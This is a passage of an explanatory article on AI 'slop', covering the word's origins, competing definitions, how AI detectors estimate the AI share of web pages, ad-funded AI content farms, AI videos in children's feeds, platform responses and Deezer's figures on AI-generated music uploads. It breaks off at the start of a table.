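# AI "slop": whether low-quality AI content crowds out good work, and whether AI output can have the depth of lasting art

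## What "slop" means and what the concern claims

"Slop" means low-quality digital content, usually made in quantity with artificial intelligence, such as articles that fill advertising websites, odd pictures and videos in social feeds, and junk books in online shops. The word is a judgement on the content and does not cover everything made with AI, though many people now use it as if it did. It has also come to stand for a wider concern with three separate claims: that such content floods the places where people read, watch and listen, that it crowds out better work, and that AI output lacks depth. Depth here means the quality that lets a book or picture reward close or repeated attention and that helps some art outlive its first audience.

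Generative models make all of this possible. These programs learn patterns from very large collections of text, pictures or sound, and produce new examples when a person gives them an instruction, or prompt. Companies began opening good image and text generators to the public in 2022, and a passable article or illustration now costs almost nothing to make. Reading and judging the result still takes a person about as long as before.

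### From pig feed to dictionary entry

The word "slop" is much older than its AI sense. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) gives the original meaning as soft mud, from the 1700s. The word came to mean food waste in the 1800s, as in pig slop, and then rubbish of any kind. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces it further back, to about 1400 and to Old English terms for dung and slime. People also used it for bad reading matter long before AI. In a comment on *Ask LLOG*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, J.W. Brewer cites an 1897 book review that contrasts reading slop with reading the books London approves of, and a 1920 comic verse whose narrator hears that slop will send his head "askew".

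On the internet the word spread through 4chan, an anonymous message board, where users in the 2010s applied it to films and other entertainment they found formulaic and lazily made. Li and Banks searched an archive of the board and found no such post before February 2010. Posts from before 2016 and the printed examples are enough to explain the present usage, though some etymologies derive it from an antisemitic coinage that appeared on 4chan in 2016.

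In 2022, programs such as DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion let anyone produce a picture from a line of text. Commenters on 4chan, YouTube and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, seem to have started calling AI content "slop" in reaction, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *First came ‘spam’. Now, with AI, we’ve got ‘slop’* (2024). The term reached more people in May 2024, when Google began placing AI-written answers above its US search results and one answer suggested adding nontoxic glue to make cheese stick to a pizza.

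The same month, the software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, took up a prediction by a writer known as deepfates that "slop" would become the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Willison, a proponent of AI models, argued that plenty of AI content is not slop, just as plenty of advertising is not spam. He applied the name only to content that someone generates without thought and pushes on people who never asked for it. His example was an AI-written Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the sights. Willison later shortened the definition, in *41 posts tagged “slop”*, to AI content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". This definition depends on the publisher's conduct, not the quality of the content.

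Merriam-Webster, which made "slop" its word of the year in December 2025, defines it as "digital content of low quality" that is produced "usually in quantity by means ...". The word "usually" allows for slop made by people, and the Cambridge Dictionary's June 2025 entry is similarly qualified. Greg Barlow, Merriam-Webster's president, said in *The word of the year is ‘slop,’ Merriam-Webster says* (Furman, 2025) that people who looked the word up wanted things that are real, and he called "slop" "almost a defiant word".

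By then the word hardly needed "AI" in front of it. The American Dialect Society had "AI slop" among its nominees for 2024 and chose "slop" as its word of the year for 2025, according to Zimmer's *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* (2026). On 1 December 2026 Oxford University Press named "slopaganda", meaning cheap AI-made propaganda on social media, its word of the year, according to the Associated Press story in JC Post's *Oxford’s word of the year reflects concern about flood of AI-generated content* (2026). In Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, the novelist and journalist Deni Ellis Béchard complains that people increasingly call all AI work slop. He thinks most of it deserves the name, but that dismissing all of it loses the minority worth keeping.

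### How scholars define it

The dictionaries leave "low quality" undefined. Three groups of scholars have tried to fill the gap, by quite different means.

In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) reason from examples. They doubt that a sharp boundary separates slop from other content and instead look for a "family resemblance", identifying three features that typical examples of slop tend to share. Superficial competence means that something looks skilfully made but has little substance, craft or wish to communicate behind it, like a work memo in perfect grammar with nothing to report. Asymmetric effort means that making it took vastless less effort than it would have taken without AI, even if the maker tried a dozen prompts. Mass producibility means that it suits bulk production and distribution, including systems that make a slightly different item for each viewer. Pieces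 of slop differ in how practical their purpose is, how personal they are and how surreal they are.

The essay is an argument and offers no data, and the features it lists are not equally useful for identifying slop. Nearly everything people make with AI, good or bad, takes less effort than it would have otherwise and is easy to mass-produce. Only superficial competence separates slop from other AI content, and readers disagree about whether a polished surface has substance beneath it. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and in comparing slop to kitsch they warn against settling the question out of contempt.

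In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tried to make slop measurable by asking 19 experts, most of them in language technology or writing, to define it and list its marks. Only 11 had come across the word in connection with AI. The team sorted the answers into three themes and seven kinds of fault. The first theme, the usefulness of the information, covers low density (many words, little content) and irrelevance. The second, its quality, covers factual error and bias, which here often means a missing point of view, as in a film review that gives the budget and the star rating but no opinion. The third, style, covers repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence and the wrong tone. Irrelevance came up most often, in nine of the 19 answers.

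The team then had professional copy-editors apply the list. Five took part in a pilot and met to agree on what the terms meant, and three of them went on to do the main work. They reviewed news articles, some by human reporters and some by AI models working from the same headlines, and short AI answers to search queries. An editor first marked each text as slop or not, then highlighted the faulty passages and labelled each with its fault. Under the written guide, a text did not count as slop just because an editor recognised it as AI-written.

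On the yes-or-no question they barely agreed at all. Shaib and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two people with what chance alone would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The editors called 36% of the articles slop on average. Two people who each pick 36% of texts at random would agree on about 54% of them (0.36 × 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.64), so a kappa of 0 here means about 54% agreement. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Shaib and colleagues attribute these low scores partly to the label being uncommon, but a second statistic that adjusts for that gave only 0.07 to 0.21. Agreement was somewhat better on the news articles alone.

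The editors agreed much more on where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted in the news articles overlapped with passages that another had highlighted. These figures aren't corrected for chance, and one editor marked about 13 passages per article while another marked four, so some overlap was to be expected anyway. Still, the more passages the editors highlighted in a text, the more likely they were to label it slop (a correlation of 0.63). Padding, digression and poor tone predicted the label in news articles, while factual errors and bad structure predicted it in the search answers.

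The study was small, with three editors sharing 55 texts, and its news articles came from 2024 models. The pattern is still believable, since prize jurors can find the same weak paragraph and disagree on whether it ruins the piece. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, did no better as a judge. Using the editors' full guide, it labeled 8% of the texts slop, while the humans labeled 34%.

Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, dated between January 2023 and October 2025, in which ordinary users wrote the phrase "AI slop." They sorted what people said into themes, and a single post could fall under several.

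| Theme | Posts and comments | Typical complaint or remark |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | Fused bodies, cruelty to animals, plots that make no sense, false facts |
| Platforms that push it | 110 | Feeds full of repeats, "not interested" buttons that do nothing |
| Resistance | 103 | Blaming creators and executives, blocking, quitting |
| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoyment, sometimes guilty; nostalgia for the older internet |

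In 35 cases the defect was simply that a machine had made the content. One poster liked the message of an AI image but asked for a human artist to redraw it. Another 68 posts and comments expressed enjoyment, and some of their writers argued that the content could not be slop because it was good. Li and Banks include this disagreement in their definition of slop as AI-generated content that has such defects, that platforms' incentives help to spread, and that audiences contest. Their sample leans toward people with a grievance, since at least two of the forums exist largely to collect AI failures and the search found only people who use the phrase. One author did the coding and the other reviewed it. The study is good evidence of the range of meanings people give the word, but poor evidence of how common each one is.

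The definitions differ even on ordinary cases. Suppose a website uses AI to generate an accurate, well-organised summary of a court ruling and posts it without anyone reading it first. The summary is slop by Willison's test if nobody asked for it, but not by Merriam-Webster's definition, and the copy-editors would have found little in it to highlight. Some of the Reddit posters would reject it once they learned that AI wrote it. A count of slop therefore depends heavily on who does the counting. Researchers who want a number tend to count AI-made content instead, because whether AI made something is at least a matter of fact.

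### Flood, crowding out and depth

The flood claim is about quantity, and two quantities are easy to confuse. The supply share of AI content is its part of everything that people upload or publish. Its attention share is its part of what people actually read, watch, hear or buy. Suppose a video site receives 10,000 new videos in a day, 4,000 of them made by AI. The supply share is 40%. If the human-made videos draw 495 views each on average and the AI-made ones 7.5, AI gets 30,000 of the 3,000,000 total views, an attention share of 1%. A headline could truthfully report either figure. AI's attention share can also exceed its supply share, because a single item can draw a very large audience. Li and Banks describe one AI-made video, a melodrama about a jilted ginger cat, with 186.5 million views.

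Supply figures over several years can show that a channel is filling up with AI content. Showing that much of this content is slop also requires judging its quality, and showing that the slop reaches people requires figures on how much attention it gets.

The crowding-out claim is that AI content causes other work to be rarer, harder to find or worse paid than it would otherwise have been. A high share of AI content in the supply does not establish this, and neither does a fall in artists' earnings, which may have begun earlier or have another cause. Useful evidence compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. For example, the difference-in-differences method compares the change in a trade that AI affects with the change in a similar trade that it affects less. The worry is common among users; Li and Banks found posters who feared for "genuine creators".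 Crowding out could happen in three ways.

One way AI content could crowd out good work is by taking attention from it. People have limited time, and a search page or feed has limited space near the top. An AI item that appears there displaces something else, and readers get nothing from a fine article they never find.

Creators' income can fall even when their audiences don't shrink. A publisher who used to commission a drawing may generate one with AI instead. A platform may pay creators from a fixed pot, so more works mean a smaller share for each. Economists call it dilution when the number of works grows faster than the available money and attention, so each work gets less.

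The remaining way slop can crowd out good work is by overloading the people who decide what to accept, such as magazine editors, volunteers who maintain free software and moderators of research archives. An editor who can read 100 submissions a month and receives 100 can keep up. If 100 machine-written ones arrive as well, half of the submissions have to wait, including good ones. This happens because effort is asymmetric: the sender may spend a minute on a piece that takes the editor half an hour to read. The magazine's readers may never see any AI text, so the attention share of AI text stays at zero. But its supply share among submissions still wears the editor out, and she may then close submissions to everyone.

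None of these routes is certain to operate. People who generate a comic birthday picture often would never have paid an artist for one, and in those cases no artist has lost a commission. Kommers and colleagues argue that much slop meets this kind of demand, which human makers could not profitably serve.

The claim about depth is worth testing for AI output in general, because if slop is low-quality by definition, "slop lacks depth" is trivially true. People make the general claim in a weak form and a strong one. The weak form is that most of what people now produce with AI is worth only one look. Experiments in which readers compare human and AI work without knowing which is which are relevant here, though readers may miss on a first reading what they would notice on a third. Measurements of the tendency of AI outputs to resemble one another more than human works do are also relevant, since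 a story can seem fresh until the reader has read many like it.

The strong form of the concern claims that generative models are a medium that cannot produce work with depth, whoever uses them and however hard they work. No number of bad pictures could prove this, though one convincing counterexample would refute it. Durability, meaning that people still value a work long after its first audience and fashion have gone, is even harder to test because the tools have been in wide use only since 2022. The closest available evidence is the history of earlier media that critics said could not be art, especially photography.

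The three claims don't have to be true together. A channel can fill with rubbish that nobody opens. If AI work did have the depth of the best human work, readers would have less to complain about, but human authors would probably lose more ground to it than they do to slop.

### Detectors and the figures they produce

Most figures for supply share come from an AI detector, a program that estimates whether, or how much of, a text, image or song was machine-made. Some detectors learn from large sets of labelled human and machine examples. Others, such as DetectGPT and Binoculars for text, use a language model to measure how predictable the wording is, because machine text tends to be more predictable. Both types produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item counts as AI-made. A low threshold flags more human work by mistake (false positives), and a high one misses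 more machine work (false negatives). Shaib and colleagues cite a reported 0.95 for detectors of the second type, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This means roughly that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text 95 times in 100. That is a strong result, but such detectors still make errors at any threshold.

Those errors shift the total in a predictable way. Let *s* be the true share of AI items in a collection, *h* the fraction of AI items that the detector catches and *f* the fraction of human items that it flags wrongly. The detected share *d* is then

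*d* = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI articles and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 10% of the articles on a site are AI-made, the detector will flag 13.5% of all articles, and a third of those will be the work of people. It will flag 5% on a site with no AI articles, and 56% on a site where the true share is 60%. The detector therefore overstates small shares because of false alarms and understates large ones because of missed cases. A researcher who knows the catch rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f* can calculate the true share *s* from the flagged share *d* as *s* = (*d* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*), which turns the 13.5% back into 10%.

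The values of *h* and *f* come from test collections, which may differ from the material under study. New models write differently from the ones the detector learned from, and people can edit AI text or tell the model to avoid the usual signs. The news articles that Shaib and colleagues used include a set that models wrote under that instruction. A detected share is therefore an estimate, and a change from one year to the next may partly reflect changes in the models or the detector. There is also no agreement on whether a report that a person drafted and a model polished counts as human or AI writing.

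## Articles and videos made to earn advertising money

Much of the AI content that people complain about exists to earn advertising money. The business is older than generative AI. In 2023 the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, reported that 21% of ad impressions (single showings of an ad) appeared on "made for advertising" websites, according to Adalytics's *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads*. These sites carry as many ads as possible and offer readers little else. Their owners used to hire cheap writers to fill them, and AI has removed most of that cost.

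### How the business works

A website owner earns a small sum each time an ad appears on a page, and a video maker can earn one for views. An item is worth making when the average income from an attempt exceeds its cost. Leaving aside the little that failures bring in, the condition is

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that an item becomes a hit, *V* is what a hit earns and *c* is what an item costs to make. Suppose one video in 1,000 becomes a hit and a hit earns $500. An attempt then earns 50 cents on average. An animator who charges $200 a clip would lose money on those terms, while someone who generates clips for ten cents each would make a profit. Luck also matters less as the attempts add up. With 1,000 clips the chance of at least one hit is 63%, and with 3,000 it is 95%.

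Some YouTubers teach this method to others. At a Brookings (2026) event on AI slop and children, a speaker described tutorials on earning money from small children's attention with videos of animals, the alphabet and nursery rhymes. The videos are "faceless", meaning the maker never appears. The speaker recalled the advice as "make them at scale and something will trend". Payment rules can strengthen the incentive. According to Li and Banks, TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays mainly for virality and requires at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days. A creator with one hugely popular video can meet that requirement more easily than a creator with a small, loyal audience.

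Researchers at DoubleVerify, a company that checks where advertisers' money goes, found a network of more than 200 sites whose operators had accidentally left their AI instructions readable in the sites' code. *Inside an AI Slop Factory* (Nagornov, Geles and Bader, 2026) names the network AutoBait and reprints the instructions. Each site looks like an independent lifestyle blog. The operators supply a title and the number of slides, and a language model writes the slide show, with the most shocking slides first. The operators tell the model to write literal headlines, such as "A sore that won't heal", and to put fear, anger, shock or relief in every paragraph. They use separate instructions to generate pictures that look like casual phone photos rather than AI images.

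A slide costs about four cents to make and the longest slide shows have 56 slides, so even those cost less than $2.25. Each slide can hold eight ads, which refresh every few seconds, so a reader who clicks through all 56 sees at least 448 ads. If advertisers paid $1 per thousand impressions, a round figure assumed for illustration, that reader would bring in about 45 cents, and five such readers would cover the cost of the slide show.

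Nagornov and colleagues describe income beyond that point as "pure margin", but this leaves out the cost of attracting readers. The business is also called "arbitrage" because it buys visitors cheaply and sells their attention for more. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks that run ads showing AI-generated women who offer companionship, then send people who click to pages full of other companies' ads. DoubleVerify estimated that these networks drew over two million visits a month in early 2026, and that a single network earned in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which would be a good living for a small team. DoubleVerify sells a tool for avoiding such sites, so its estimates are weaker evidence of what the business earns than the leaked code is of how it works.

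DoubleVerify's researchers also argue that every ad dollar spent on these pages is taken from a publisher that pays for journalism. That is surely true of some of the money, but advertisers were already spending heavily on such sites in 2023, before AI could have done much to multiply them, and no one has measured how much AI has added to publishers' losses.

AutoBait is a single network, but *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) examined the motives behind AI websites in general. It looked for sites whose informative prose is mostly machine-written, with little human input. He and Govindan scored 15 pages from each site and classified the site using all the scores, because a detector that misjudges single pages is much less likely to misjudge most of the pages on a site. In tests, the method wrongly labelled only about 0.12% of human-written sites as machine-written.

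In He and Govindan's broad web sample, 79.6% of AI-dominated sites were run with a clear financial motive, compared with 59.9% of other sites. Many of these AI-dominated sites belonged to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, that had used AI to fill out a website. Across the sites they examined, AI-dominated ones more often used AdSense, Google's entry-level advertising service (16.9% against 12.1%), and less often carried subscription or donation links (3.1% against 8.6%). He and Govindan conclude that such sites tend to earn from single visits and do little to bring readers back.

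Some owners run many sites. In the largest group that He and Govindan found, 18 sites sharing one AdSense account held more than 290,000 posts. Each site covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another 32 near-identical sites carry no ads but link to websites in a Russian network whose members buy links to raise their search rankings. Other operators take over old web addresses. HackySackGame.com was an empty page in 2013 and later carried injury advice. The former address of a nonprofit called the Center for Governmental Studies later hosted blog posts on topics ranging from weather to tattoos.

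### The AI share of web pages

In October 2025, Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies attract visitors from search engines, published an early estimate of the share of new articles written by AI. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* ran one AI detector on 43,000 English articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and estimated that the AI share first passed half in November 2024. The detector also flagged 4.2% of the articles from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a period when few people could write articles with AI.

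Graphite has since replaced that study with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), which averages the results of three detectors on 55,400 articles. Each detector flagged fewer than 2% of the older articles. The AI share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025, and it was 49.9% a year later. Graphite counts only pages that are labeled as articles and give a publication date, the kind of page that marketers produce in bulk. Common Crawl also misses some paywalled sites that block it, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), and people presumably write most of what those sites publish. The AI share of all new writing online is therefore probably less than half.

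Academic estimates for new pages are lower. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues sampled English pages for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 from the Internet Archive, another public store of old web pages. They tested the longest paragraph in the earliest saved copy of each page. By mid-2025, their detector classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

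The share is smaller among all pages, old and new. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. The figure was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Pew also ran a second, commercial detector on 62,370 of the pages, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Because most pages were plainly human-written, the detectors would often agree by chance, so kappa, which corrects for this, is a better measure. The kappa of 0.61 indicates that they matched fairly well overall but often disagreed on doubtful pages.

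Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied a much larger sample of 5.1 million pages in many languages from 2019 to 2026. They corrected for detector errors, as the formula in the previous section does, but used separate error rates for different languages, kinds of site and text lengths. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

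| Source | Material | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, first quarter of 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in January–July 2026 | 21% of sites |
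| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |

Most of the difference between the estimates comes from what each study counted. Graphite's flat trend and the rising one that Visokay and colleagues report are also partly compatible, because the share of AI text on the whole web rises as long as new pages contain more of it than old ones. But a steady 50% of new articles would not by itself make that overall share grow faster. AI text may be spreading to other kinds of page, or owners may be using AI to rewrite existing pages.

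Two estimates for pages only in English are harder to reconcile. Visokay and colleagues give 33%, more than three times Pew's 10%, although both used Common Crawl and the same main detector. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about two-fifths of the archive. Even if none of those pages contained AI text, including them would lower the 33% only to about 19%. Pew tested all the text on a page, including any menus and notices, which may hide signs of AI in the main text. It also made no correction for missed cases. These differences would all tend to make Pew's figure lower, but nobody has shown that they account for the whole gap.

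The figure from He and Govindan is a minimum, for a different reason. Their share of AI-dominated sites rose to 25% among sites first archived in early 2025 and then dipped. They suspect the dip occurred because their free detector fails to recognise newer models. Their method missed every test site they built with several 2026 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector caught all the sites they made with a newly updated AI website builder, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 to run the free one.

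None of these studies judged the quality of the pages, though Dolezal and colleagues came closest. They checked whether false statements were more common in months when more of the sampled text came from AI, and found no significant link (a correlation of −0.19). However, 75% of the US adults they surveyed thought AI had brought them more false information. With only about 33 months to compare, the test could easily miss a modest effect, but the result does count against the idea that the new pages are mostly false.

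### What search engines show

Search rankings give a rough idea of how large a share of attention AI pages get. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* looked up 31,493 search terms on Google in June 2025 and classed 14% of the articles on the first two pages of results as AI-generated. Among articles ranked first, the share was only 7%. The detector had a 4.2% false-alarm rate, so the true shares are probably nearer 10% and 3%. Of the articles that ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity cited in their answers, 18% were classed as AI-generated.

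Graphite compares the 14% with the half of new articles that AI writes, and concludes that AI articles do badly in search. This exaggerates the gap, because Google's results include articles written long before ChatGPT existed. The right comparison is with pages of every age. At the growth rate that Visokay and colleagues report, AI text would have been on about 20% of English-only pages in June 2025. The gap between 20% and 10% or 14% is much smaller than the one Graphite describes.

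Graphite also compared an AI article with a human one for the same search term and found that the human article tended to rank higher. But human articles may be on older and better-known sites, and Graphite warns that many other things affect ranking.

Bing, Microsoft's search engine, seems to rank AI sites only slightly lower than other sites. In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 Bing searches using the titles of wikiHow guides and classified the sites in the first 20 results. AI-dominated sites made up 13.6% of those they could classify, and at least one appeared in the top ten for 44% of the searches. The median rank was 12 for AI-dominated sites and 11 for the others. The Google and Bing studies also differ in type of question and unit of counting, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that AI content has a modest disadvantage on Google and almost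 none on Bing.

Part of that disadvantage may arise without any detection of AI. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, the measure Google's founders built their search engine on. A site scores highly when many other high-scoring sites link to it. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the bottom tier, which holds small businesses, local groups and personal sites. The difference remained after they allowed for language, length and type of web address.

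A person who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time on the top tier, although it holds only about 4% of pages. Any search engine that gives weight to links will therefore show a smaller share of AI pages than the web contains. Newcomers without links face the same disadvantage even if they write every word themselves.

Operators of AI content sites complain that the business has become harder. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found many users reporting lower income from ad-funded websites from 2024 onwards. One asked how anyone's fully AI-written blog could still be growing after a Google update in March. Users blamed people who ask chatbots instead of searching, and the AI summaries that Google places above its results. Those summaries reduce ad views for content farms and honest publishers alike, because readers who get their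 answer on the results page don't visit the sites.

### Pictures and videos in social feeds

The first widely noticed examples of AI content made for a feed appeared on Facebook. The best known was "Shrimp Jesus", a set of pictures that merged Christ with shellfish. In 2024 the researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Some pages sent people to ad-filled websites, some seemed to be running scams, and others were collecting followers for no clear purpose. One post with an AI image was among the 20 most viewed on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views. The feed also showed such images to people who did not follow the pages. DiResta and Goldstein chose pages that already posted AI images, so their study describes how these pages operated but does not estimate how much of Facebook's content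 came from them.

Makers of these pictures soon automated even the choice of subject. A Kenyan creator told New York magazine that they asked ChatGPT to write ten prompts for pictures of Jesus that would bring high engagement on Facebook, then gave the prompts to an image generator.

The best-known recent figure on AI videos in children's YouTube feeds comes from *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Star. Over several weeks, reporters watched videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon, Bluey and Ms Rachel, then scrolled for 15 minutes at a time through the Shorts (brief vertical videos) that YouTube recommended. In one session, after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-made pictures. The reporters checked each video by eye for YouTube's synthetic-content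 label and visual signs of AI, and also used an AI detector.

People have since wrongly repeated the 40% figure as the share of all videos that YouTube recommends to children. If each video lasts half a minute, a 15-minute session contains about 30 videos, and 12 of them would make 40%. A different starting video or account might give a very different share.

Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, used a new account and a larger sample in 2025. It counted 104 AI-made videos (21%) among the first 500 Shorts shown to that account. The two figures show that YouTube can serve many AI videos to a viewer who never asked for them, but each comes from a single account, and a reliable average would require many accounts of different ages, countries and habits.

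A single operation can draw a very large audience. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network that used synthetic news presenters and AI-written scripts about Russia's war in Ukraine. In January 2026, one of its channels announced that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the Ukrainian port in Mykolaiv. Sullivan's *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children’s Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed* (2026) opens with a much smaller example, a singing cartoon about riding in a car, which was played almost 50,000 times in five months.

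The difference between search and feeds probably has several causes. People who search have a question, and they are disappointed at once if an article doesn't answer it. Search engines also use links between websites to rank results, which favours established sites. People scrolling a feed aren't looking for anything in particular, so a video only has to hold their attention for a few seconds.

A new channel also needs no reputation, because the recommendation system can show a video to some viewers and send it to more people if those viewers keep watching. A maker who posts hundreds of videos gets hundreds of these trials. Li and Banks add that the systems treat likes and shares as signs of interest. A user who shares a ridiculous clip to mock it may therefore bring it to more people. Li and Banks also note that some researchers suspect automated accounts of inflating likes and shares.

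This explanation fits the evidence, which is limited. Web studies mostly measure text, with samples in the thousands or millions, while the best-known figures for feeds come from one account or one sitting. AI pages can also reach readers without search, as DoubleVerify's "girlfriend ads" show.

### What the platforms have done

YouTube has both encouraged AI video and tried to restrain it. Li and Banks note that Google built Veo 3, its video generator, into YouTube Shorts to make videos easier to create. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, then named "managing AI slop" as a priority for 2026. Several known removals followed questions from journalists. When The New York Times sent YouTube five channels as examples, the company suspended all five from the programme that shares ad revenue with creators and blocked them from YouTube Kids, its app for children. After Sullivan's story, it closed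 seven more channels, six for breaking its terms of service and one for spam. These closures do little to limit the business, because producers can start a new channel in an afternoon.

On 1 April 2026 Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, sent an open letter to Mohan and to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026) counts 135 organisations among the signers, including the American Federation of Teachers, along with child psychiatrists and educators. The letter asks YouTube to stop recommending the videos, and YouTube's recommendations determine how many children see them. According to Fortune (2026), the New York Times reporters had found such videos throughout YouTube Kids, which the company presents as a safe, curated space.

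Other companies have given users some control. Pinterest lets people choose how much AI content they see, and TikTok has tested a similar setting and expanded its automatic labels. Li and Banks cite research in which the "not interested" button, offered by several platforms, often seemed not to work.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been more welcoming. Connor Hayes, its vice president for generative AI products, expected AI accounts to exist on its platforms the same way human accounts do. Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice president, said the site treats slop the same as content made by people. Meta also runs Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, which critics blame for lowering the quality of what people see. OpenAI's Sora app offered a similar feed and has since closed. Videos made with Sora 2, the model behind the app, had spread widely on other platforms, so the closure does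 not show a lack of demand for AI video.

### Does slop supply something people want?

Kommers and colleagues give an economic explanation for all this material. They argue that each person would gladly watch or read some things that nobody makes, because the audience is too small to cover the cost. Economists studied this balance between variety and cost long before AI, under the name "optimum product diversity". When making an item costs almost nothing, a tiny audience is enough, and the item doesn't have to be very good to be worth having. Kommers and colleagues give examples such as a conversation with a simulated Lewis Hamilton, the racing driver, or a realistic picture of oneself walking on the moon.

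The argument works well for things people generate for themselves, such as the moon picture, and has some force for strange entertainment that a studio would probably have refused to pay for. In March 2026 an account posting *Fruit Love Island*, an AI parody of a reality show with fruit as the contestants, became one of the fastest-growing on TikTok in the United States. People have to choose to follow an account, so its growth is better evidence of what they wanted than a view count would be.

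The demand argument is much weaker for the advertising business. Nursery rhymes, home tips and war news are among the best-supplied subjects. AI children's videos often imitate CoComelon, which already has a huge audience, and readers could find out what a suspicious mole looks like without AutoBait. The 18 sites on eggs and similar subjects are narrow because one keyword can catch one kind of search. Advertisers, not readers, pay for these pages, and they pay for each impression, so a page can make a profit even if every visitor regrets the click. Li and Banks also report critics' objection that the demand argument overlooks social harms such as damage to privacy and creative communities.

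The billions of views that a defender of the argument could cite reflect both how many people a feed's recommendation system showed the videos to and how many of those people chose to stay. Suppose the system shows an AI clip to 1,000,000 people, of whom 10% watch to the end, and a human-made clip to 50,000 people, of whom 60% do. The AI clip gets 100,000 complete views and the human-made clip gets 30,000, even though people shown the human-made clip were six times as likely to finish it.

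The example is extreme, since a system that rewards watching would normally stop promoting a clip that 90% of people abandon. Views are therefore some evidence of preference, but only that viewers liked a video well enough compared with whatever the system would have offered next. They might not have picked it from everything available, or been glad afterwards that they watched it. The evidence is weaker still for toddlers, who may watch whatever comes next, possibly without a parent in the room.

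Platforms could test the question directly by giving a random group of users a feed with fewer AI videos and comparing how long people stay, how often they return and how satisfied they say they are a week later. A switch for turning AI content off, like the ones Pinterest offers and TikTok has tested, would give simpler evidence if the companies published how many people use it. If most users who find the switch turn AI videos off, the view counts reflect the recommender's choices more than the audience's preferences. If most leave them on, the argument made by Kommers and colleagues would have more support for feeds than it does now, although people rarely change any setting.

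## Machine-made songs on a streaming service

Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, has run its own AI detector since January 2025 and publishes both the share of new tracks that are AI-generated and the share of plays they get. By mid-2026, about half of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated. Those tracks drew between 1% and 3% of plays, and most of those plays came from bots.

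### Uploads and plays

Deezer's detector looks for traces in the sound, usually inaudible, that programs such as Suno and Udio leave when they turn a prompt into a finished song. Each program's traces differ, so the detector can often identify which one made a track. Deezer (2026) reports that the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those rates, it would measure a true AI share of 50% as 49.9%. The error rates come from the company's own tests, and a new generator might escape the detector for a while. Deezer's count also leaves out songs that people made partly with AI.

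Deezer has updated its figures every few months. The table draws on We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026), LexisNexis, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) and two of the company's own announcements, the later of which is *AI music toggle lets users filter content* by its press officer, Wendel (2026). The "other tracks" column is calculated from the two columns before it.

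| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day | Source |
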